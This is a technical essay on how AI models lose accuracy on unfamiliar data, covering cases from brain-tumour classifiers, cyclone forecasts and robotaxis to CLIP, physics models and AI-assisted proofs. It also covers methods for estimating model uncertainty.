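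Some medical models lose less accuracy at new hospitals. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 39 studies, with 11,558 patients, of models that classify brain tumours from MRI scans. The main task was to tell glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from a metastasis, which has spread there from elsewhere. Outside the centres that supplied the training data, average sensitivity and specificity, the shares of each tumour type classified correctly, fell from 88.9% to 83.8% and from 83.0% to 80.7% respectively. When models also had to consider lymphoma, they recognised only 70.6% of metastases, but that task is harder, so the result does not measure the effect of a new hospital. The studies used existing scans and many had methodological flaws, so results in everyday use could be worse.

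### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting allows a more controlled experiment, because researchers can remove one kind of event from the training data and keep everything else. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours.

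The full training set was a detailed reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. The researchers made a second set by removing every moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 or stronger cyclone. The lower the pressure at a storm's centre, the stronger the storm. This removed a quarter of the data, so they made a third set, as a control, by removing the same amount at random from the moments without such storms. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

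The networks trained on the full data forecast these storms fairly well, although they tended to make them too weak. The control group also forecast them fairly well, so a smaller dataset was not in itself a problem. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones failed. If a forecast began while a storm was still weak, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening near the lowest tropical pressures in the training data. If the forecast began when the storm was already strong, the predicted storm weakened. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, these networks forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

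Nothing in these forecasts indicated that they were wrong. An average score would not have revealed the problem either, because all three groups did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help. They get their energy in a different way, and their pressure and winds are related differently. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, as Sun and colleagues found when they trained further networks with strong cyclones removed from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. These networks forecast that every test storm in the ocean with the missing cyclones would strengthen, and many of the forecast storms reached pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as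 the networks trained on the full data. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly reveal where a storm is, and a network could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places.

The experiment covered one network and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other networks that learn in the same way to have the same weakness, but they did not train any of those on data without strong storms.

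Newer models forecast real cyclones well when their training data includes strong ones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN, a Google DeepMind model, with physics-based forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went. Its advantage in predicting weather variables such as wind and pressure was also larger around cyclones than over the whole globe, which suggests that its skill is not limited to ordinary weather. But FGN underestimated peak winds, which the physics-based forecasts matched more closely.

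A storm's path is easier for AI models to learn than its strength because, as Sun and colleagues point out, paths depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare even when the storm is. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

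### Construction zones on freeways

Driverless cars also encounter unusual conditions outside planned experiments. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

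Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in other states as well. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that this was the second pause since Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. The first came in May, after earlier incidents in construction zones, and a recall of the fleet followed. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars returned to freeways in July, so the second pause shows that the changes had not fully solved the problem.

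The company's recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), gives two possible faults behind the spring incidents: the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or they failed to recognise the construction zone. If they did not recognise the zone, more examples of such zones might help. If they recognised it and drove in anyway to avoid something else, the fault was in how the software weighed one danger against another. The November incidents may have had other causes.

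News reports cover these failures but not the construction zones that the cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports. Waymo's good overall crash record also doesn't establish how well its cars handle closures, because closures make up a small part of their driving.

### Comparing the drops

The table compares some of these results on one scale. The last column shows the error rate in the new conditions divided by the error rate in the familiar ones.

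| Task and new conditions | Familiar | New | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model, rebuilt test | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, best model, rebuilt test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 |
| Brain tumours, other centres (sensitivity) | 88.9% | 83.8% | 1.5 |
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 4.4 |
| Toxic comments, worst-served group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 5.6 |
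| Wildlife photographs, worst new collection | about 97% | about 36% | about 21 |

The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, which nearly tripled its errors. The best ImageNet model lost 10.7 points, and its errors rose by about 60%. Someone who planned around the original error rate would therefore have underestimated errors by a larger factor with the CIFAR-10 model. The two largest multiples come from the worst group and the worst collection, whereas the brain tumour figures are averages over many centres, some of which could have equally bad results.

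The size of the drop is hard to predict from how different the new conditions look to a person. ImageNet models lose 11 points or more on new photographs from the same website, but models often lose very little on reviews of products they weren't trained on. Presumably, words such as "disappointed" mean much the same in a review of a toaster as in a review of a book.

The kind of shift matters more for what new data can do. The toxic comment filter had seen every group in training, so reweighting the groups recovered 14 of the 36 points without any new comments. The wheat detector needed some images from the new regions. More patients labelled from billing codes would only have fitted the first sepsis model more precisely to Epic's definition, so the Michigan hospitals would have needed new labels. FourCastNet needed examples of strong tropical cyclones, but some could come from a different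 ocean.

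## Does broader training data solve the problem?

If training on strong cyclones from one ocean can prepare a model for those in another, developers might collect data so varied that few conditions remain unfamiliar. How well this works depends on how much a model can learn about one condition from examples of others.

### Two positions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued since 2017 that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and the amount of training. He repeated this in February 2026, according to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026). By this argument, varied data makes most unfamiliar conditions familiar, and large models learn rules that carry over to the rest. For example, El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* (2026) reports that language models trained on rigorous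 mathematical proofs get better at reasoning in general.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since 1998 that neural networks can generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it. He repeats the argument in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025). On this view, broader data does not solve the problem, because networks interpolate between their examples and there are always new conditions that the examples don't cover. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he grants that networks handle new conditions better than they did in 1998, but he still calls handling them the core challenge.

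One of Marcus's examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that leading models solved small towers but almost never solved one with eight discs, and that giving them the procedure did not help. An eight-disc tower takes 255 moves but follows the same rules as a smaller one. He acknowledges that many people also fail at eight discs, so the length of the task may matter as much as its novelty.

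He reports a similar result in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026). Two neural networks that control robots never completed a four-block version of the puzzle, which was new to them. A hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program completed it 78% of the time. However, the better of the two networks completed the three-block version only 34% of the time, so novelty explains only part of its failure.

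Counting driving conditions helps illustrate the disagreement. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) describe each condition by its scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day (day or night), and whether the other road users are cars or animals. These five factors have 13 values but 96 combinations, a few of them unlikely, such as snow in summer. A model that learned the effect of each factor separately might need examples of only the 13 values, while one that learned each combination separately would need examples of all 96. With ten more yes-or-no factors, developers could realistically cover the 33 values but not the roughly 98,000 combinations.

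### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the original ImageNet test also did better on the rebuilt one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how general this pattern is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar images. They transformed each model's two accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and plotted one against the other.

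In most comparisons, the models lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test. It was 0.98 for satellite images, where the test images were at least three years newer than the training images and accuracy was measured only in the region where each model did worst. Models trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training data lay on the same line as models trained on all of it. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on unfamiliar images too, but only by as much as the line predicted.

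Miller and colleagues proved that a line like this appears in a simple mathematical model. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs of each form a round cloud in a space with many dimensions. In new conditions, the distance between the centres of the clouds is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For any classifier with a flat boundary through the midpoint between the clouds:

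Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in familiar conditions)

The approximation gets better as the number of dimensions grows. The table applies it with α/γ = 0.7, the value the researchers used in a simulation:

| Familiar accuracy | Accuracy in new conditions | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 15 |

A developer who cut the error rate on familiar cases by a factor of 100, from 10% to 0.1%, would cut the error rate in new conditions by a factor of only about 12. Both rates keep falling as the model improves, but the ratio between them grows, so a test on familiar cases becomes a worse guide to the error rate in new conditions unless the developer knows the line relating the two rates.

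### Where the line breaks

Under some shifts, accuracy in familiar conditions does not reliably predict accuracy in new ones. Miller and colleagues trained many versions of the program that looks for tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital. Among versions with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than a coin flip, to 95%. Training on randomly altered copies of the slides narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

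The kind of disturbance matters too. When the researchers added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as real images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

Wrong labels can even reverse the slope of the line relating accuracy in familiar conditions to accuracy in new ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks to recognise objects in satellite images. They corrupted each label with a probability of 50%, and used a dataset in which the region of the world was a shortcut for predicting the label. Among networks that had fitted every training label, those that were more accurate in familiar conditions were less accurate in new ones. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean, and more weakly positive when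 the networks had not fitted all the wrong labels.

This happens because a network cannot fit a wrong label using the features that determine the right answer, so it has to use irrelevant ones. Suppose a positive score gives the right answer, and the relevant features give a case a score of 1. The network also gives each of several irrelevant features a weight of 0.1. If new conditions lower each irrelevant feature by 0.5, the answer is still right with ten such features, because the score only falls to 0.5, but it is wrong with forty, because the score falls to −1.

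At a fixed rate of label errors, a larger dataset contains more errors to memorise, so the network may use more irrelevant features. In the researchers' simulations with a linear classifier, adding more noisy data raised accuracy in familiar conditions but lowered it in new ones. They also proved that a linear classifier's error has a lower limit that grows with the number of irrelevant features it uses. The proof assumes that the new conditions leave the relevant features unchanged and shift the irrelevant ones in a harmful direction on average, and that the classifier's scores are not far from zero. A 50% noise rate is far above the 12% of labels that Volkov and colleagues found to be wrong in ImageNet's validation set, so the effect on ordinary datasets may be much weaker.

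Miller and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the model. An opponent can violate that assumption. Go programs that play better than any human have lost to otherwise weak programs that were trained to exploit them and won by steering the game into positions the stronger program misjudged. Developers then trained the Go programs further on such positions. This protected them better against known attacks than against new ones, and opponents trained against the updated versions still found ways to win.

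### CLIP and its training images

The line describes models trained on data for one task. A model also trained on other data may be more accurate in new conditions than the line predicts from its accuracy in familiar ones. Researchers call the difference effective robustness. In the calculated example above, the line predicts that a model with 90% accuracy in familiar conditions will get 81.5% in new ones, so a model that gets 86% instead has an effective robustness of 4.5 percentage points.

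Broader training data does not always raise accuracy on unfamiliar images beyond what accuracy on familiar images would predict. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further, on other tasks. The networks improved on both familiar and unfamiliar images. On satellite images, the relationship between the two accuracies was the same as for networks without ImageNet training, but on wildlife camera photographs it was different. The researchers suspect that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help networks recognize animals photographed from new angles. Those viewpoints may be of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from above.

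CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, had much higher effective robustness than earlier models. A 2022 study by Fang and colleagues traced this to the mix of images in CLIP's training data, and found that the captions, the training method and the number of images mattered little. The variety might have taught CLIP features that work on any image, or the data might have included the kinds of images in the tests. In 2023, researchers removed near-duplicates of the test images from a similar training set, and models trained on the remaining images were still mostly robust, which seemed to favour the first explanation.

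Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, noticed that the pruned dataset still contained many renditions, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons. They made up at least 6.4% of its 187 million images. To remove the whole category, the researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on photographs and renditions:

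| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on photographs matched the model trained on random web images in effective robustness on new photographs, but it was less than half as accurate on renditions. Clear renditions make up only about 8 to 14% of the random images, so a fairly small share of them was enough to make the difference. On most of the rendition tests, models trained on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on the same number of random images, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images.

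The models did learn something about drawings from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance for tests with so many categories, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. In a separate check, about 5% of the images that the filter accepted as photographs were something else, so the true transfer may be slightly smaller than it appears.

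This result supports both positions. A developer who wants a model to recognise sketches can train it on a web collection that includes them, as the first position recommends. But training on photographs alone did not give the model a general ability to recognise objects in any style, so a web-trained model's success on sketches is weak evidence that it will succeed on a kind of image that the web lacks.

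### Training methods designed for robustness

Specialized training methods have not reliably got more out of the same data than ordinary training. Many are designed to keep a model from relying on differences between the conditions in its training set, such as which hospital a slide came from. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared several of these methods in a common set of tests called DomainBed, and carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the best of them. The three methods that Koh and colleagues tried on the WILDS collections also mostly failed to beat ordinary training.

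A newer comparison found larger differences between methods, but only on very unfamiliar data. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset by how much its images and categories differed from ImageNet's. The fine-tuned model tended to do worse on datasets with higher scores (correlation −0.76). All the methods performed about equally well on the datasets closest to ImageNet, but the researchers' own method did significantly better than earlier robust fine-tuning methods on the most distant ones.

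Their method teaches CLIP to recognise an image's style and content separately, then classifies the image using features that are statistically unrelated to style. Forcing the entire model to ignore style, as many older algorithms do, gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers argue that this makes CLIP lose useful knowledge. Their method also uses 4,096 computer-generated images in 512 styles, so some of its advantage may come from broader data.

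Son and colleagues also tried to remove from CLIP what it had learned about drawings and other images from a collection called DomainNet. The resulting model was 45.5% accurate on the collection's sketches, compared with 57.2% for a control model, and averaged 45.5% on the 33 datasets, compared with 49.7% for the control. Existing methods for robust fine-tuning did much worse when they started from this model. But it also lost about 3 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so some of the damage was general.

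### Driving in new conditions

Mallak and Maalouf tested driving models in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. One model, trained only on dry rural summer days, scored 100% in those conditions but 60.6% on dry urban summer days. When the researchers added rural summer nights to the training data, its score on urban days rose to 70.1%, although it still had no examples of city driving. Its score on rural days fell only slightly, to 98.3%.

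The first position predicts this sort of transfer, but it was uneven. On rainy urban days, the score fell from 80.7% to 78.7%. The researchers ran 100 simulated drives in each new condition, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

More recordings from the same conditions helped only a little. When a small model that learned only from driving was trained on 14 recordings of rural summer days instead of 5, its average success in new conditions rose from 52.4% to 57.2%. The season could matter more than the number of recordings. A model trained on one autumn recording scored 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for a model trained on five spring recordings.

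The researchers got by far the largest gain by keeping the 14 summer recordings but replacing the raw images with features from networks already trained on very large collections of images unrelated to the driving task. Average success in new conditions rose from 57.2% to between 84.0% and 88.5%, depending on the network. With these features, success stayed above 85% even when three factors changed at once.

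The image collections presumably contained many cities and night scenes, so the conditions were new to the driving program but probably not to the network that supplied its features. As with CLIP's sketches, this supports collecting broad data, but it doesn't show how a model would handle something absent from all of it. The best network took more than two seconds per decision. CLIP's features gave 86.4% and took about four times as long as the small model, which took 17 milliseconds.

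### Physics beyond the training range

Simulated physics lets researchers control exactly what is new. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, trained models of five designs to predict how systems such as waves and chemical reactions change over time. Every training set combined three regimes, from slow changes with simple starting patterns to fast changes with complex ones. The sets were equally large but contained different proportions of each regime. The researchers then tested the models at speeds slower or faster than any in training:

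| Measure | Mostly simple mix | Mostly complex mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, familiar regimes | 0.240 | 0.224 |
| Average error, new speeds | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Relative gap, new speeds | 4.33 | 4.98 |

The relative gap is a model's error at the new speeds divided by its error in the familiar regimes, calculated for each physical system and then averaged. The more complex mix lowered the error at the new speeds by about 3% and the error in the familiar regimes by about 7%, and the relative gap grew. The errors in Miller and colleagues' simple model behave the same way, so a growing relative gap alone does not mean that the complex data did harm.

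A few very large ratios also inflate the average gap. With a third, balanced mix, the average gap at the new speeds was 4.8, but the median was 1.9. All the mixes contained the same three regimes, so the comparison tests the effect of changing their proportions more than the effect of adding new kinds of data.

Chu and colleagues' results on pretraining are harder to reconcile with the first position. Developers had pretrained these designs on many physical systems, hoping that the knowledge would transfer. The researchers compared pretrained and untrained versions of the same size on 40 combinations of design and physical system. Pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 and slightly increased it on average. Larger pretrained versions often did better, and the largest was the best in 23 of the 40, but a quarter of the larger versions did worse than the smallest. Broad data about physics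 therefore helped these models much less than broad image data helped the driving models.

### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, researchers can give a model a problem that nobody has solved, so its training data cannot contain a solution. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm the next day that every step was valid.

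Other long-open problems had been resolved earlier that autumn. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October OpenAI released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain computing problems are.

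These proofs are strong evidence that such systems can do more than reproduce solutions they have already seen. Before these results, the mathematician Terence Tao said in IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* that AI "really struggles" outside the literature and its training data.

The proofs do build on existing ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes an account in which Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Stepanov used for a related problem. Alpöge guided the work towards a setting similar to a simpler case, and Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. The Navier–Stokes proof uses forcing, an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. Tao had said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new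 connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account sounds closer to a new connection. If interpolation includes finding connections like that, it is a much weaker limit than Marcus's argument suggests.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that it took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That guidance is a good reason not to credit Claude alone, but it does not account for the steps Claude contributed, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked autonomously, though under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

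He also disputes that recent progress came from scale. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written before these proofs, he attributes the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to the conventional software around the model. The proofs cannot settle this dispute, because the systems that produced them combined large models with conventional proof checkers, and nobody has published a comparison that separates the effects of training data, model size and software.

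Solving an open problem is also different from being reliable. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 0.1% chance of success. At least one of 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed, and a proof checker can reject the failed ones. A self-driving car entering an unfamiliar construction zone has only one attempt and no such checker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything that can definitely be tested. Understanding AI says the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

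### Which kinds of novelty broader data covers

New combinations of familiar conditions seem to be among the easiest kinds of novelty for models to handle. After Mallak and Maalouf added rural nights and dry urban days to the training data, their driving model scored 93.1% on rainy urban days, up from 80.7% when trained only on rural days. Its score on urban days with animals rose from 63.6% to 87.5%. When trained on the mostly simple mix, Chu and colleagues' models had an average error of 0.298 on new combinations of familiar speeds and starting patterns, much closer to their error in the familiar regimes than to their error at new speeds. Developers may therefore not need examples of every combination, at least when there are only a few factors.

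Values outside the training range are harder for models to handle, as with the new speeds in the physics tests. Broader data helps when it contains something similar from elsewhere, such as strong cyclones from another ocean. Similar examples also help with new styles of image. Training on photographs gave CLIP some ability to recognise drawings, but training on drawings more than doubled its accuracy.

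Some changes happen only after developers have collected the data. A hospital may adopt a new definition of sepsis, or an opponent may study the finished model and look for its mistakes. Older data can contain similar changes, but it cannot show which definition the hospital will choose or which mistake the opponent will find.

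## How can a model estimate what it does not know?

Developers cannot collect data on every condition in advance, so it would help if a model's confidence fell on unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary training does not reliably ensure this. Most methods for estimating a model's uncertainty either compare the predictions of many models or measure how far an input is from the training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

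A classifier computes a score for each possible answer, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score of answer k and pₖ is its probability. With two possible answers, the probabilities depend only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 2 gives the leading answer a probability of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

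These probabilities can be very misleading far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks built from ReLUs assign almost 100% probability to some answer when an input is far enough away. Since a ReLU outputs either its weighted sum or zero, the network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes at a constant rate. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the score that rises fastest exceeds the others by a growing margin, so its probability approaches 100%.

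For example, suppose the gap between two scores grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance. The network is then 88% confident at a distance of 4, 98% at 8 and 99.995% at 20, even if no training examples lie beyond 4.

The theorem applies to almost every direction, provided that no two scores depend on the input in exactly the same way in the outer regions. Hein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a normally trained network would break this condition. The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel brightness has a maximum, so they also measured confidence on images. A network trained on CIFAR-10's ten categories had an average confidence of 95% on ordinary test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise, although none of the ten categories was correct for the house numbers or the noise.

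In a radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, each training example adds to the scores of inputs near it, and its contribution shrinks to almost nothing with distance. Far from all the examples, the scores are therefore nearly equal, and each of K answers gets a probability of about 1/K. The same training data can lead to near certainty with one architecture and complete uncertainty with the other.

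### Why the examples do not teach ignorance

Training changes a model only through its loss on the training examples. Two models that make the same predictions on those examples have the same loss, even if one is unsure everywhere else and the other is certain, so the examples don't favour the unsure one. How a model behaves where there are no examples depends on its architecture, its starting values and any other assumptions developers build in.

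Developers could add training examples that the model should be unsure about. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every answer equal probability on noise images, including versions slightly altered to make the network as confident as possible. This did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10. Confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten answers, and confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%.

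But confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs that show other kinds of object but look much more like the original training images than noise does. The extra training also didn't prevent high confidence far from the data. The model still reached 99.9% confidence, typically when a noise image was multiplied by 45 instead of 8. Artificial examples therefore help with inputs that resemble them, but developers still have to guess what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

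### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct a model's confidence is temperature scaling. After training, developers divide all the model's scores by one number, the temperature T, and choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled examples. If T is 2, a score gap of 4 becomes a gap of 2, and confidence drops from 98% to 88%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

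In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that adjusting confidence with a single number reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of adjustable values overfitted the held-out images and increased the error to 25.5%. One number was enough because the network was overconfident in much the same way throughout. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, and this extra confidence carries over to new images that it gets wrong.

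Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model handles in use. It also does not prevent overconfidence far from the data. In the example where the gap grows by 0.5 per unit, a temperature of 2 only doubles the distance at which the model reaches a given confidence.

### Averaging over many models

Many settings of a network's weights may fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Bayesian averaging uses all of them. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights before any data arrives, and then shifts probability towards the settings that fit the data. The prediction is an average over all settings:

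p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y is the answer, D is the training data and w is a setting of the weights.

Suppose two settings fit a set of daytime images equally well. On a night image, the first gives a 90% probability of a pedestrian and the second gives 10%. If the two settings are equally likely under the prior, the average is 50%. If the prior odds are 99 to 1 for the first, the average is about 89%. More daytime images don't change these odds, because both settings fit them equally well. The model's uncertainty at night therefore depends on the prior. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the choice of prior for neural networks as under-examined.

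Computing an exact average over millions of weights is infeasible, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference replaces the true distribution over weights with a simpler one, typically a separate bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from something closer to the true distribution, but takes far more computation. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and fits a bell curve around its final weights. Methods that take less computation can be poor approximations. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 study that used a computationally intensive method as a reference and found that less intensive ones often differed substantially from it.

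Monte Carlo dropout is easier to add to an existing system. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. For Monte Carlo dropout, developers leave it on after training, run each input through the network several times, and average the results. They store only one network, but ten runs take ten times as much computation as one. The runs all use parts of the same trained network, so they tend to repeat its mistakes. The variation between runs also depends on the share of units switched off, which developers choose.

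A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting values. These networks can reach quite different solutions, whereas most methods that need less computation explore only variations on one. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates. But five networks need five times the training, storage and computation of one, and they can still all be wrong in the same way if they learned from the same data.

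### Separating noise from disagreement

Once there are several models, their predictions can be used to divide the total uncertainty in two:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

This is the same split as in Young's day-and-night example, with the choice of member in place of the hidden value J. The average entropy of the members serves as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The table compares two pairs of models on a yes-or-no question:

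| Predictions (yes/no) | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The average prediction is the same in both rows. In the first, each model makes a fairly confident prediction but the predictions conflict, so the right kind of data could resolve the disagreement. In the second, both models give a probability of about 50%, which is correct for the grey smudge at dusk if half of such smudges are people.

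One criticism is that the split depends on which models the developer considers. Suppose the true relationship between two quantities is a curve, but the developer allows only straight lines. With enough data, all the plausible lines nearly coincide, so their predictions barely differ and the remaining error looks like noise. If the developer had allowed curves, the same data would have removed much of that error.

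The split also depends on what counts as one member. Suppose we replace each member in the first row of the table with a pair of models, one giving 90/10 and the other 10/90, and average each pair's predictions. Both new members then give 50/50, so disagreement drops from 0.53 bits to zero without any new information, while total uncertainty stays at 1 bit.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. He grouped them into 12 pairs, then into larger groups, and finally into two groups of 12, treating each group's average as one ensemble member. As the groups grew, disagreement between their averages about photographs of house numbers fell sharply and became a slightly worse guide to which images were unfamiliar. This happened because the average of a larger group is closer to the average of all possible models.

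Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside large networks, because a wide layer combines many units much as an ensemble combines its members. In his experiments with networks that classify handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less with each other, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothes, which were not in their training data. This fits a theoretical result that infinitely wide networks, under certain training conditions, all learn the same function whatever their starting values, so an ensemble of them would show no disagreement, even far from the training data.

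Disagreement was still useful when it was lower. The wider networks were slightly better at ranking clothes as more uncertain than digits, although another study that Kirsch cites found that detection got much worse with networks trained on CIFAR-10. Kirsch also recovered some of the lost disagreement by selecting ten parts of a single wide network that differed as much as possible. These parts disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks, but their combined entropy was a worse guide to unfamiliar images than the original network's. Kirsch considers his explanation a hypothesis because other causes could produce the same pattern.

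A blind spot shared by every network in an ensemble is a more serious problem, because different starting values cannot supply information that is missing from the training data. If every network learned to tell cows from camels by the background, they might all give a cow on sand a 95% probability of being a camel. The disagreement would be zero and the total entropy only 0.29 bits, so the ensemble would look confident. The five networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong tropical cyclones had a real blind spot of this kind.

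### Measuring distance in a single pass

Another group of methods needs only one network and about one run per input. They use the network's features, its internal description of an input, to measure how far the input is from the training data. DUQ, from 2020, learns a central point for each category and gives lower confidence the farther an input's features are from the nearest point. DDU, from 2023, estimates how densely the training examples fill the space around the input's features. SNGP, from 2022, replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

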